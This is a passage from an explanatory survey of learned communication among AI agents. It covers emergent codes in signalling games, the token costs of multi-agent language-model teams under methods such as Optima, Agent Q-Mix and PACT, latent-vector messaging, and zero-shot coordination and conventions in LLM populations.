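Researchers also asked whether a learned code would resemble human language. In a referential game, a sender and a receiver see the same two images, but only the sender knows which is the target. It then sends one symbol, and both agents earn a reward of 1 if the receiver picks the target. In *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016) trained agents to play this game with photographs of 463 kinds of object and vocabularies of 10 or 100 symbols.

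The networks earned a reward for telling two images apart, and every pair of networks succeeded at least 99% of the time. Senders with a generic architecture used only two symbols, roughly for living and non-living things, while senders whose architecture compared the two images feature by feature used up to 58. Even then, the groups of objects that shared a symbol matched human categories only loosely. The reward didn't require a closer match, since a code can distinguish two images without containing a word for a category such as "cat".

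Lazaridou and colleagues then had the sender alternate between the game and a labelling task, in which it learned the conventional names of 100 kinds of object. The sender and receiver still communicated perfectly, and many symbols now matched the objects' names. The researchers showed people pairs of images, most of them without any of the named objects, together with the sender's word. People picked the right image in 68% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. The sender chose "dolphin" for a stretch of sea, and all ten people who judged that pair picked the right image. The sender had learned familiar words by imitation and learned from reward to use them to pick out a target.

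### Testing whether a message matters

In a referential game, success proves that the players communicate, because the receiver has no other way to identify the target. In most tasks an agent can also act on its own observations, so a high score is much weaker evidence of communication. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, where an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observed or does, from positive listening, where receiving a message changes another agent's behaviour. Communication requires both, and they correspond to the two differences in the payoff formula.

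A common test of signalling is speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message m and its own next action a:

SC = Σ_a Σ_m p(a, m) × log [ p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m)) ]

Speaker consistency is zero if the message reveals nothing about the speaker's action. Lowe and colleagues measured it in games where two agents saw a new table of payoffs each round, exchanged messages and then acted. With two actions each, speaker consistency was 0.202, and one agent seemed to announce its next move. They then repeated the training but replaced every message with a random one before it arrived. Speaker consistency was still 0.198, although the original messages could not have influenced the other agent.

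The messages correlated with the actions because the same network layers produced both. Any feature that distinguished one action from another also distinguished the messages. When separate networks produced the actions and messages, speaker consistency fell to 0.028.

Lowe and colleagues tested whether agents listen to each other by changing only the incoming message and measuring how the recipient's action probabilities changed. They call this effect the causal influence of communication. The message had almost no effect in 89% of the smallest games and 99.9% of the largest, because the agents could already predict each other's moves from the payoffs.

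One way to test whether a team's messages are useful is to train another team without a communication channel and compare their rewards. If the team with messages gets more reward, the messages probably helped. Agents may still be communicating when the rewards are equal, since teams can sometimes reach the same reward through conventions that need no messages. Switching off the messages of a trained team can give misleading results, because a network may fail on inputs that were absent from training even if the messages contained nothing useful.

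### Teaching small agents a human language

In *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025) gave small agents a simple language instead of waiting for a code to appear. A hand-written program turns each observation into a short description, such as the direction in which an agent sees prey. The agents learn to hunt by PPO with a shared reward, and two further objectives teach them the language. In captioning, the agent learns to produce the description l = (t₁, …, t_K) of its observation o by minimising

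−Σ_k log p(t_k | o, t₁, …, t_{k−1})

In contrastive learning, the network learns to give matching observations and descriptions similar internal representations, and mismatched ones different representations.

These agents' messages averaged only 1.19 tokens, but on all five tasks they did better than three kinds of agents that used learned numerical codes. Part of the benefit came from learning the language itself, since agents that learned it but could not communicate still did better than silent agents that had not learned it. Describing prey apparently helped the networks represent the prey's location.

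People could also use the language. When the researchers inserted a message saying that prey was to the north, the agents became more likely to go north, though their reaction to "west" was less clear. But these meanings came from the researchers rather than from reward. The researchers had decided in advance what was worth reporting, and each new task needs its own rules for describing observations.

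### A language model as protocol designer

Bae, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had a language model design the protocol. In their method, LMAC, GPT-4.1 reads a description of the task and of what each number in the observations means, then writes a program that turns observations into messages. To check the program, a separate network tries to reconstruct the full state of the game from what each agent has seen and received. The language model revises the program twice, once to add information that agents could not recover and once to even out what different agents know. Small agents then learn to play using the finished protocol.

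One StarCraft task shows what the revisions do. Ten exploding units must reach an enemy together, but only a flying scout can see it. In the first draft, the scout reports the enemy's position relative to itself. This is little use to units that don't know where the scout is, so the first revision adds information about the scout's position. The second adds a common reference point and the identities of the units that each agent can see. Across four such tasks, the average win rate was 68.5% with the first draft, 77.8% after one revision and 82.9% after both.

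The content of the messages explains most of LMAC's advantage. On the scout task, LMAC won 96.2% of games. When Bae and colleagues used TarMAC's messages but kept the rest of the training method, the win rate fell to 25.2%, close to TarMAC's 22.5%. Learned messages can even do harm. In a version of StarCraft with random units and positions, QMIX agents, which send no messages, won about twice as often as TarMAC agents.

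| Win rate (%) | Terran | Protoss | Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX, no messages | 61.7 | 48.4 | 34.8 |
| TarMAC | 29.7 | 22.6 | 15.5 |
| LMAC | 67.9 | 58.0 | 42.2 |

Designing a protocol with LMAC takes about 70,000 tokens and costs $0.23, because the language model never runs during play. But LMAC needs a written description of what the observations mean and access to the full state during training. It scores draft protocols by how well agents can reconstruct that state, so reward trains how agents use the messages, not the protocol.

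### What a pretrained model changes

A pretrained language model removes much of the difficulty in Lewis's game. If the helper in the coding pair could write that aux returns true for prime numbers, the main coder could probably interpret the message without any training. The action in the payoff formula would then already depend on the signal, so an informative message could earn reward from the first update. The model can also pick out some of what is worth reporting, as LMAC's first drafts show.

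A language-model agent still has to learn which details a particular teammate lacks, when to send them, and how far to trust what it receives. Training on text also rules out DIAL's shortcut of passing gradients through messages, because ordinary gradients do not pass through sampled words. MAPoRL, for example, has to evaluate a message by the scores that follow. Fluent messages do not prove that the agents receiving them use them. The attention-blocking experiment in which Zhang and colleagues found a lazy reasoning agent was in effect a test of whether the agent used the messages it received.

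## Does learning make communication cheaper?

Every message in a team of language models takes compute to write, and more compute for each agent that reads it. Training can teach agents to write less or to address fewer teammates. A rule in the prompt can do the same without training, so a fair test of learned communication needs to include such a rule as a baseline.

### Four separate costs

Suppose eight agents each broadcast a message of 200 tokens to the rest of the team. They write 8 × 200 = 1,600 tokens. Each message has seven readers, so together they read 8 × 7 × 200 = 11,200 tokens. For N agents and messages of m tokens,

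written = N × m

read = N × (N − 1) × m

Doubling the team to sixteen doubles the writing to 3,200 tokens but raises the reading to 48,000.

Further rounds increase the number of tokens read, because a language model usually receives the whole conversation at every call. If the eight agents broadcast three times and reread all earlier messages each time, they write 4,800 tokens and read 11,200 + 22,400 + 33,600 = 67,200. Storing the results of earlier processing makes rereading cheaper, and providers usually charge less for a token read than for a token written, so neither count alone determines the cost. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats communication tokens as a separate category of cost, alongside tokens for prompts, reasoning, retrieved documents and final answers.

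Communication also adds waiting time. A model reads its input in parallel but writes one token at a time. If each message takes four seconds to write, eight agents need four seconds when they write simultaneously and 32 seconds when they take turns, although they write the same number of tokens.

The fourth cost is training, which the developer pays once. It is worth paying only if the team handles enough tasks afterwards:

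break-even number of tasks = cost of training / saving per task

### Training on short, successful dialogues

Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Optima*, trained pairs of agents to solve tasks in few words. In some tasks each agent held half of the documents needed to answer a question. In others, one agent solved a problem and the other criticised the solution. A single model with eight billion weights, Llama 3, played both agents. Each conversation τ received the score

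R(τ) = task score − λ₁ × (tokens in τ / tokens in the longest attempt) + λ₂ / loss(τ)

The second term penalises length relative to the longest conversation sampled for the same question. The third rewards readability using loss(τ), which measures how improbable the conversation's least likely turn is under the original, untrained model, so ordinary language scores better than private shorthand.

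On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from two documents, λ₁ was 0.6. Ignoring readability, a fully correct answer receives a reward of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 after the longest conversation and 0.94 after one with a tenth as many tokens. A wrong answer receives a negative reward however short the conversation is.

Training proceeds in rounds:

1. In most tasks, the untrained agents first converse in randomly chosen formats, such as lists or structured data. The program keeps the best-scoring conversations, deletes the format instructions and trains the model to imitate what remains.
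2. The updated model produces new conversations, and the program scores them.
3. The program trains the model on the best conversations, or on pairs of alternative turns from the same point in a conversation, making the better turn more likely than the worse one. A hybrid version alternates between the two.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, for six rounds of training in all.

The reward therefore selects training examples, whereas in MAGRPO it weights a policy gradient. The table gives results for the hybrid version, with the average number of tokens per question in brackets. Mathematics is scored by accuracy, and the two question-answering sets by F1, which measures word overlap with the right answer. AutoForm prompts the agents to use concise formats, without training them.

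| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 25.6 (124) | 20.5 (140) | 71.5 (231) | 23.9 (330) |
| Untrained debate | 28.4 (571) | 25.9 (544) | 72.5 (515) | 29.8 (1,518) |
| AutoForm | 28.2 (98) | 24.7 (118) | 71.0 (411) | 26.1 (644) |
| Optima, hybrid | 55.6 (63) | 74.2 (55) | 80.4 (247) | 29.3 (488) |

Optima used 89% fewer tokens than debate on HotpotQA and 68% fewer on MATH. AutoForm used a prompt to achieve 93% of Optima's reduction on HotpotQA, cutting tokens from 571 to 98, but only 39% of Optima's reduction on GSM8K.

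Learning still reduces token use by a worthwhile amount compared with AutoForm. On all eight tasks in the study, Optima's hybrid version used 24% to 71% fewer tokens than AutoForm and scored higher. AutoForm's brevity sometimes reduced its accuracy. On ARC-C, a set of school science questions, it scored 60.2%, compared with 71.4% for debate and 77.1% for Optima.

The gain in accuracy is harder to interpret, because Optima was trained on questions from each task and the baselines were not. Some of the gain may come from practice on the tasks, such as learning to give the short answers that score well on F1. Comparing Optima with a single agent trained on the same questions would show how much of the gain depends on communication.

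Chen and colleagues also removed the length penalty. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the hybrid version's score then fell from 74.2 to 63.5 as its token count rose from 55 to 220. But the version trained only on pairs of turns improved from 66.1 to 72.9 as its count rose from 36 to 183. Even without the penalty, both versions used far fewer tokens than debate, so rewarding success and readability had already shortened the conversations. Removing the readability term instead cut the hybrid's count from 55 to 38 tokens, but it lowered the score from 74.2 to 66.7 and made some messages unreadable.

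However, training does not always reduce communication. For example, communication increased during the training of Avalon-M1.

### Learning who speaks to whom

A team can also save tokens by leaving out recipients. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Q-Mix*, kept the language models fixed and trained a small network to decide who communicates. In each round, every agent takes one of six actions:

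- work alone
- broadcast to everyone
- send a message to one teammate
- collect messages from everyone
- pass its output to the next agent for checking
- exchange messages with one partner

Together the choices determine who receives what in that round. After two or three rounds, another model reads all the agents' outputs and writes the final answer. The small network learns the value of each action using QMIX, the method that combines the agents' individual values into one for the team. With GPT-OSS-120B as the language model, the reward was

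R = 1.25 × accuracy − 0.10 × min(tokens / 10,000, 1)

Using 1,000 tokens on a task instead of 10,000 raises the reward by 0.09, as much as an increase of 7.2 percentage points in the chance of a right answer would. The token penalty is therefore mild, and it stops growing at 10,000 tokens.

On 70 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, the trained team had the highest accuracy, 92.9%, and used 112,000 tokens, while the other multi-agent methods used between 471,000 and 2.71 million. The learned behaviour varied by subject. Agents mostly broadcast on competition mathematics, often worked alone on programming problems that the model could already solve, and sent targeted messages on MMLU-Pro. Jiang and colleagues trained a separate network for each subject, so a hand-written rule for each subject would be a natural baseline, but they do not report one.

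In *Learning Who Talks to Whom*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) retested Agent Q-Mix on other benchmarks and found smaller savings. They also introduced their own scheduler, ACTS, which considers each agent's role. It can pick any number of partners and can switch an agent off, which saves the model call as well as the message. The conversation ends if fewer than half the agents remain active. The table shows tokens per question, in thousands, and accuracy for three-agent teams using GPT-OSS-120B. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very difficult questions from many fields.

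| Method | HotpotQA, tokens | HotpotQA, accuracy | Last Exam, tokens | Last Exam, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 5.8 | 20.0 | 4.5 | 42.4 |
| Untrained debate | 14.1 | 21.4 | 12.3 | 42.8 |
| AutoGen | 16.0 | 32.0 | 13.8 | 41.2 |
| Agent Q-Mix | 8.7 | 40.0 | 7.9 | 38.4 |
| ACTS | 7.1 | 46.7 | 6.4 | 43.2 |

Agent Q-Mix used 38% fewer tokens than debate on HotpotQA and 36% fewer on Humanity's Last Exam. Over nine benchmarks with GPT-OSS-120B, ACTS used 15.4% fewer tokens than Agent Q-Mix, and its average accuracy was 3.2 percentage points higher. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it used 13.8% fewer tokens, and its average accuracy was 6.2 points higher.

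A single agent is the more demanding comparison. On HotpotQA, the extra tokens produced a large improvement. On Humanity's Last Exam, ACTS used 42% more tokens than one agent to answer about two more of the 250 questions correctly, and Agent Q-Mix used 76% more and did worse. ACTS had partly learned to avoid unhelpful communication on that test. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it switched agents off in 21.3% of decisions there, compared with 4.2% on HotpotQA. But it still used tokens on some communication that barely changed the result.

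Li and colleagues also replaced the learned choice of partners with fixed partners for each role. Average token use rose from about 6,000 to 8,100, and accuracy fell from 75.0% to 72.5%. This is better evidence for learned routing than a comparison with debate, because the rest of the system stayed the same.

### Bidding for the right to speak

In *Cost-Effective Communication*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) let agents compete for a limited budget of tokens. In their method, DALA, each agent drafts a message, and a trained network predicts how well the team will do if every agent receives it. The program subtracts the average prediction for all the drafts from this prediction and divides the result by the message's length. This gives the agent's bid, which is set to zero if it is negative. An auction then accepts the set of messages with the highest total bid among those that fit the budget.

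Suppose the budget is 200 tokens. Agent A bids 6 for a message of 150 tokens, B bids 4 for 100 tokens, and C bids 3 for 100. B and C win, because together they bid 7 and fit the budget exactly. Each winner pays for what its presence costs the other bidders. Without B, the best choice would be A's message, worth 6. With B present, the only other winner is C, worth 3, so B pays 6 − 3 = 3. By the same reasoning C pays 6 − 4 = 2. The payments reduce the agents' rewards:

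reward = α × (progress on the task) − β × payment

Fan and colleagues train the agents with MAPPO, a version of PPO with a central critic. An agent sends a full message, a summary, a few keywords or nothing, depending on its bid. The team shares the progress, but each agent makes its own payment.

On GSM8K, bidding teams based on a GPT-4 model from 2023 used 6.2 million tokens and answered 96.2% of the questions correctly. Debate used 22 million tokens and reached 90.2%, and a single agent used 3.5 million and reached 85.4%. The closest competing method, which prunes links between agents, used 7.5 million and reached 95.8%. Bidding used 72% fewer tokens than debate but only 17% fewer than pruning.

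The payment seems to matter, because without it average token use on GSM8K and MMLU, another knowledge test, rose from 3.2 to 6.2 million, and accuracy fell by about 8 points on GSM8K and 7 on MMLU. Fan and colleagues also found that agents chose silence in about a third or more of cases with a small budget, but in only 3% to 6% with a large one. They interpret this as learned restraint, but the formula also produces silence, because bids depend on the difference from the average and at least one agent should therefore bid zero in every round. A silence rate of 3% would then require teams of more than 30 agents, so the actual procedure probably differs from the published formula.

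To bid, every agent has to draft a message before it knows whether it may speak, but only the winners' messages count toward the budget. Rejecting a draft means teammates don't have to read it, but the agent has already done the work of writing it. The auction also makes everyone wait for the slowest draft.

### Savings from a fixed format

*What Should Agents Say?* (Huang, Wu and Zhang, 2026) presents PACT, a protocol that reduces communication without training. PACT allows only three fields into the shared history: "action" (what the agent did or what should happen next), "state" (the evidence) and "result" (the output that the next agent needs). An agent may reason at any length before it writes these fields, but agents in later turns do not see that reasoning.

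The largest reduction came from SWE-agent, a coding program that Huang and colleagues tested on 500 real software problems with a model of 14 billion weights. Tokens per solved problem fell by 47%, from 2.46 million to 1.30 million, while the number of solved problems fell from 128 to 121. Model calls hardly changed, so nearly all the reduction came from rereading less. The result shows how many tokens a long history uses, but it is little evidence about conversation between agents, because SWE-agent ran as a single agent and its messages went to its own later turns.

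In OpenHands, another coding program, PACT reduced tokens per solved problem by 10%, from 3.82 million to 3.43 million. The program solved 115 problems instead of 97, so its total use rose from about 371 million to 394 million tokens.

Experiments with real teams give more relevant figures. The table shows, for Qwen3 models of three sizes, how many fewer tokens PACT used than a team of the same size that passed on unrestricted text. In the two-agent task, each agent held half the evidence. In the four-agent task, the agents planned, criticised, revised and solved in turn.

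| Model size | Two agents, HotpotQA | Four agents, average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | 29% | 10% |
| 14 billion weights | 31% | 20% |
| 32 billion weights | 46% | 42% |

PACT also scored higher than unrestricted text in all six comparisons. With the 8-billion-weight model, for example, F1 on HotpotQA was 69.9 with PACT and 59.5 with unrestricted text.

Shortening messages further can worsen results and increase total token use. When Huang and colleagues had agents pass on only the result, without the action or the evidence, F1 on HotpotQA fell to 64.3 and total token use rose by 13%. In an earlier test, agents that sent only the output of their work took more turns to finish, which roughly tripled the cost. A penalty on the length of the whole conversation, like Optima's, counts these extra turns, whereas a limit on each message does not.

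Huang and colleagues did not compare PACT with a trained method, so it is unknown how much training would save beyond PACT. The two learned schedulers saved 38% and 50% on HotpotQA compared with debate, and PACT saved 29% to 46% compared with unrestricted text. The models and baselines differ, but these results don't suggest that learning which agents should speak saves much more than prescribing what they say. The two savings could add up, since a scheduler reduces the number of recipients and PACT shortens what each one reads. Optima's saving of 24% to 71% over AutoForm is the best direct evidence that training saves more than a good prompt alone, at least for small models.

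### Sending internal states instead of text

In latent communication, models exchange internal vectors instead of words. Before a language model chooses a token, it computes a hidden state, a vector of several thousand numbers. Choosing the token discards most of this vector. A choice among 32,768 tokens carries at most 15 bits, while a vector of 2,560 16-bit numbers occupies 40,960 bits. The vector may hold much less useful information than that, but it has room for alternatives that the chosen word omits. In early work, Ramesh and Li (2025) blended one model's activations, the numbers inside its layers, into another model's computation.

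In *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced Interlat, a method in which a sender writes a plan and the receiver gets the hidden state behind each token instead of the token itself. A small trained adapter converts these states into a form the receiver can use. The sender still generates the full plan and the receiver still reads one vector per token, so this step alone saves nothing. To save time, they trained a second model to produce a much shorter sequence of vectors directly. With as few as eight vectors, communication was up to 24 times faster. The rest of the task takes as long as before, and in a simulated household the receiver still needed about nine actions per completed task.

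With full-length messages, the seven-billion-parameter receiver completed 70.5% of familiar household tasks, compared with 67.1% for an agent trained on written plans. On MATH it reached 36.9%, slightly below the 38.4% for written reasoning. To check whether the receiver used the message, Du and colleagues substituted hidden states from a different task. Its success rate on household tasks fell to 61.4%, about the same as with no message.

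Vectors accumulate as the number of senders grows. *LatCom* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compresses the vectors from all senders together, which lets it remove what they have in common. In its experiments, three senders produced 40 vectors each, and a compressor reduced these 120 to 64. With a model of four billion weights, the team averaged 76.3% on seven benchmarks, compared with 75.6% for a team that used text and 74.4% for Interlat's approach, retrained for the same setting.

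LatCom was on average 2.46 times as fast as LatentMAS, an earlier latent method that forwards everything. Because LatentMAS is also latent, this figure does not measure an advantage over text. LatCom also reduced output tokens by 70.3%. Reading 56 fewer vectors saves little time, so shorter answers probably explain most of the speed-up. The compressor learned from question-answering sets with short answers, which may have encouraged brevity.

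Neither method learns from a team reward. Interlat trains the receiver to reproduce correct responses, to respond differently to matching and mismatched messages, and to stay close to what it would do with a written plan. LatCom freezes the senders and the receiver and trains only the compressor, using the receiver's error on known answers. Both can send gradients back through the message, as DIAL did, because the message consists of continuous numbers rather than written text. A team reward could in principle train such a channel too, but these results are not evidence that it would.

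Latent messages also require access to the models' internals, which commercial services usually do not give. The sender and receiver can come from different model families if the receiver is trained for it, as Du and colleagues showed with Qwen and LLaMA models. People cannot read the messages, so a developer cannot inspect them to find out why a team failed.

### Do the savings carry over and repay the training?

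Percentages from different studies are hard to compare, partly because the studies count tokens differently. Debate on HotpotQA took 571 tokens per question in Chen and colleagues' tests, 13,520 in one of Huang and colleagues' tests and 14,100 in Li and colleagues'. The models and the number of agents also differ, but the first figure almost certainly covers only the tokens the agents wrote, since a single agent used just 124 per question, too few to include the several documents that come with each one.

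Reductions in token use carry over to similar tasks. Agents that Chen and colleagues trained on HotpotQA used 80 tokens on 2WikiMultiHopQA, compared with 544 for debate, and scored more than twice as high. Agents trained on MATH did well on GSM8K, but the researchers found it hard to transfer them from mathematics to science questions.

The results also depend on the model. With a newer three-billion-parameter Llama model, Optima's hybrid version brought the agents' token use on MATH down to about that of a single untrained agent (548 versus 557 tokens), but accuracy was barely higher (46.8% versus 46.3%). Judging by PACT's results, larger models seem to benefit more from short messages, but these experiments did not test Optima's training on models of that size.

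The evidence is weakest for large teams, where the amount agents have to read grows fastest. Optima's main results are for two agents, but in a test with three, trained agents also used fewer tokens and scored higher than untrained ones. The comparison between ACTS and Agent Q-Mix used three agents. Jiang and colleagues tested up to ten and report that token use grew more slowly than team size. Accuracy on a hard mathematics set rose from 18% with one agent to 38% with four, but only to 41% with ten, so most of the later agents' tokens improved accuracy very little.

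The reported savings leave out the tokens spent on training, though two of the studies give training times. Optima took up to 12 hours on eight A100 graphics processors for most tasks, or 96 processor-hours, and about twice that for MATH. If one such processor can generate 1,000 tokens a second when it serves many requests at once, it could generate about 346 million tokens in 96 hours. Optima saves 508 tokens per HotpotQA question compared with debate, so it would take about 680,000 questions to save that many tokens. Compared with AutoForm, it saves only 34 tokens per question, so it would take about ten million questions.

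A small scheduler makes up for the tokens used to train it much sooner. Agent Q-Mix trained for 50 attempts per subject, which took 30 to 60 minutes, mostly spent waiting for the language model. If each attempt used 10,000 tokens, training would take half a million. If the scheduler then saved 5,400 tokens per question, as it did compared with debate on HotpotQA, it would make up for its training after about 93 questions. The team always uses more tokens than a single agent, so the extra tokens are justified only if they produce better answers.

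## Do learned conventions work outside the team that made them?

A team that trains together can settle on signals and habits that only its members understand. In Lewis's signalling game, two pairs that learned opposite codes both succeed every time, but both fail every time if they swap receivers. This failure cannot be predicted from their original scores, because both pairs had reached the maximum.

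Each code is a convention. Several ways of signalling would work equally well, and each agent keeps to the one the others use. Researchers test how well conventions work with new partners by comparing self-play, where agents play with the partners they trained with, and cross-play, where agents from separate training runs play together. Zero-shot coordination is success with a partner the agent has never trained with.

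### Removing arbitrary choices from training

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) measured how well agents play with unfamiliar partners in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25. Players see each other's cards but not their own, and they use a limited supply of hints to tell a partner which cards have a certain colour or number. Small networks trained by ordinary self-play scored almost 24 with their training partners, but only 2.5 with agents from separate training runs. One agent hinted the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", while another took the same hint to mean "play your second card".

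Their remedy, Other-Play, trains an agent to do well with a partner that has made its arbitrary choices differently. The designer lists the game's symmetries, the relabellings that change nothing important. In Hanabi these are the permutations of the five colours. Ordinary self-play looks for the pair of policies π¹ and π² with the highest expected return J(π¹, π²). Other-Play instead maximises

E_φ[ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ]

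where φ is a randomly chosen relabelling. In practice, the program gives each agent its own random permutation of the colours in every training game, so what one agent sees as red may be blue to its partner. A private meaning for red then earns nothing.

In a game with ten levers, two players each pull one lever and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. A pair trained together in self-play learns to pull the same one of the nine and earns 1. But the nine are interchangeable, so a partner from another training run will match that choice one time in nine, for an average reward of 0.11. The 0.9 lever has a unique payoff, so relabelling can't swap it with any other lever. Other-Play agents therefore choose it and earn 0.9 with each other, even if they were trained separately.

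The table gives average Hanabi scores for 12 agents per method. The extra task in the last two rows trains an agent to predict whether its own cards are playable.

| Training method | With training partner | With separately trained agents |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play and extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play and extra task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

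The extra task alone helped about as much as Other-Play, probably because it encourages agents to act on what they know about the cards rather than on a private code. Other-Play barely reduced self-play performance.

Hu and colleagues also had 20 members of a board game club play with two of the agents. People averaged 15.75 with an Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a leading self-play agent. That self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed, so success with near-identical agents is weak evidence of success with people.

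Some private codes are unaffected by relabelling. One Other-Play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which stays the same however the colours are permuted. So would a rule that any colour means "play your first card", and if both rules scored the same, Other-Play's objective would not favour either. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, proved that Other-Play can fail in this way, because several incompatible policies may all maximise its objective. They added a tie-breaking rule and proved that the resulting method is optimal for the formal problem. However, zero-shot coordination is supposed to avoid arbitrary tie-breaking, so they concluded that the formal problem does not capture what researchers want.

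### Training in many environments

Other-Play also needs a list of symmetries, which is easy to write for five colours but hard for a kitchen or a conversation. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) varies the environment instead. A single policy plays both roles, as in self-play, but every episode uses a new layout.

The simplest test has two agents and two green squares, and the agents earn a reward when they stand on different squares. With a fixed layout, self-play produces a convention such as "red goes up, blue goes down", which fails with a partner that learned the reverse. Training with a varied population of partners teaches an agent to adapt, but the skill disappears if the squares move. The policy trained on random layouts scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners in a layout it had never seen, compared with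 0.955 for a perfect partner. The agents presumably learned to choose a square from the positions of both players, since a memorised direction is useless when the squares keep moving.

For a harder test, Jha and colleagues built a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ solvable Overcooked kitchens. In 100 new kitchens, agents trained in a single kitchen scored zero with unfamiliar partners, even when their training had varied the partner's behaviour. Agents trained across kitchens could cook in the new ones, but this comparison mostly tests whether agents can handle a new kitchen at all. A fairer comparison used five standard kitchens, where the single-kitchen agents had trained and the others had not. Jha and colleagues report that the agents trained across kitchens still did better with unfamiliar partners.

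Results with human partners were mixed. In an experiment with 80 participants, the cross-kitchen agents scored higher than agents trained by plain self-play or with a population of partners. They scored lower than E3T agents, which had trained in the test kitchen with randomness added to their partner's moves. Yet participants rated the cross-kitchen agents as better at cooperating than the E3T agents, and collided with them less often. Getting out of the way seems to suit many partners, although it sometimes means delivering less soup.

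Both remedies come from work on small networks that play games. Applying Other-Play to a team of language models would require a list of interchangeable messages, and nobody can write one for ordinary language. Varying the tasks is more practical, but a team that always trains with the same members might still develop private conventions across all its tasks.

### Conventions without any training

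Language models can also form conventions while their weights stay fixed, by reading a record of earlier rounds in their prompts. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had 24 copies of a model play a naming game. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of the same ten letters as a name. Both gain 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent sees its last five interactions, but the prompt doesn't mention a wider population. The points are only text in the prompt, so this is not reinforcement learning.

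Populations of all four tested models converged on one name, three of them within about 15 rounds. Populations of 200 agents also converged. Populations settled on some letters much more often than others, and the most common letters differed between models.

To find the cause, Flint Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to two letters, Q and M. Llama 3.1, with 70 billion weights, chose M in 50.8% of first interactions, indistinguishable from an even split. By the third interaction it chose M 56.3% of the time, and its populations went on to favour M. The shift came from how the model reacts to particular histories. If an agent had played M against a partner's Q and then Q against a partner's M, it returned to M 84.8% of the time. With the letters reversed, it returned to Q only 45.1% of the time.

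Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias that arises among individually unbiased agents. The agents are unbiased in their first choice, but a single agent already treats the two letters differently once it has a history. Interaction brings out and amplifies this bias.

They also tested how stable a convention is by adding committed agents that always use the other name. In a population of 48 Llama 3 agents, one committed agent (2%) was enough to overturn the weaker name. At the other extreme, Llama 2 agents abandoned the stronger name only when committed agents made up 67% of the population. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker name even without committed agents.

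Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may be reproducing their pretraining data. When given the game's prompt, a model identified the game as a coordination problem, recommended repeating a name after a success and predicted rapid convergence. Barrie and Törnberg also consider convergence trivial, since agents keep using a name that has worked.

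In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues point out that every model they asked expected a single partner. If agents locked in their first successful name, as the recommended strategy implies, different pairs would keep different names and the population would never agree. They also argue that a memorised script could not explain why a committed minority can reverse a consensus, or why the favoured names depend on the model.

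In the two-letter game, Llama 3.1 agents almost always repeated a letter after one success and switched after one failure. If they always followed that rule, two mismatched agents would swap letters, and the number of agents using each letter would not change. Consensus therefore has to come from how agents weigh longer histories, but this does not show where they learned to weigh them. Pretraining probably supplies the general skill of coordinating, while chance meetings and the model's biases determine which letter the population adopts.

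These biases might help agents that have never interacted to coordinate. Two separate populations of the same model would agree more often than chance because both favor the same letters, but populations of different models could easily settle on different letters.

### What a private notebook adds

A one-letter name is a very simple convention. In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) had two copies of GPT-5.4-mini play 200 rounds of a larger version of the signalling game, again without changing any weights. The game has eight objects that differ in colour, shape and size. In each round both agents see four of them, the sender describes one using a few letters with no agreed meaning, and the receiver guesses which one it is. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Both agents learn the answer after each guess.

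Every agent could see the last 20 rounds. Some also had a private notebook of up to 150 words, which they rewrote after each round. The table shows average accuracy in the last 50 rounds for different numbers of possible messages.

| Possible messages | With notebook | Without notebook |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| 25 | 86.7% | 74.7% |
| 27 | 65.3% | 66.0% |
| 64 | 76.0% | 58.0% |

The agents without a notebook stayed well above 25%, but they struggled with 64 messages. In single runs with that many messages, showing them 40 past rounds instead of 20 did not help, while agents with a notebook reached 94% when shown only 10. A notebook preserves a meaning after the agent can no longer see the round that established it. The notebook's advantage disappeared with 27 messages, which used three letters each instead of the two used for the 25 messages.

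With eight messages for eight objects, a perfect code uses every message. If the sender uses the same message for two objects early on, both agents must find the unused message before they can repair the code. Runs either avoided this problem and reached at least 66%, or got stuck at 56% or below.

Most agents built lookup tables, in which each message stands for a whole object. A compositional code would give each letter its own meaning, such as one letter for red and another for square. Talebirad and colleagues tested for compositional codes by measuring whether similar objects had similar messages. A perfect compositional code would score 1 on this measure, and the most accurate condition (a notebook and 25 messages) averaged about 0.1. One sender wrote down a compositional code, with letters for red, blue, circle, square and small, but its partner kept a list of whole messages.

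A newcomer has less to learn if the code is compositional. With three features of ten values each, a compositional code requires learning 30 meanings, whereas a lookup table has 1,000 entries. Many of the tables were also ambiguous, because several objects shared a message and the receiver worked out the right one from the four on display.

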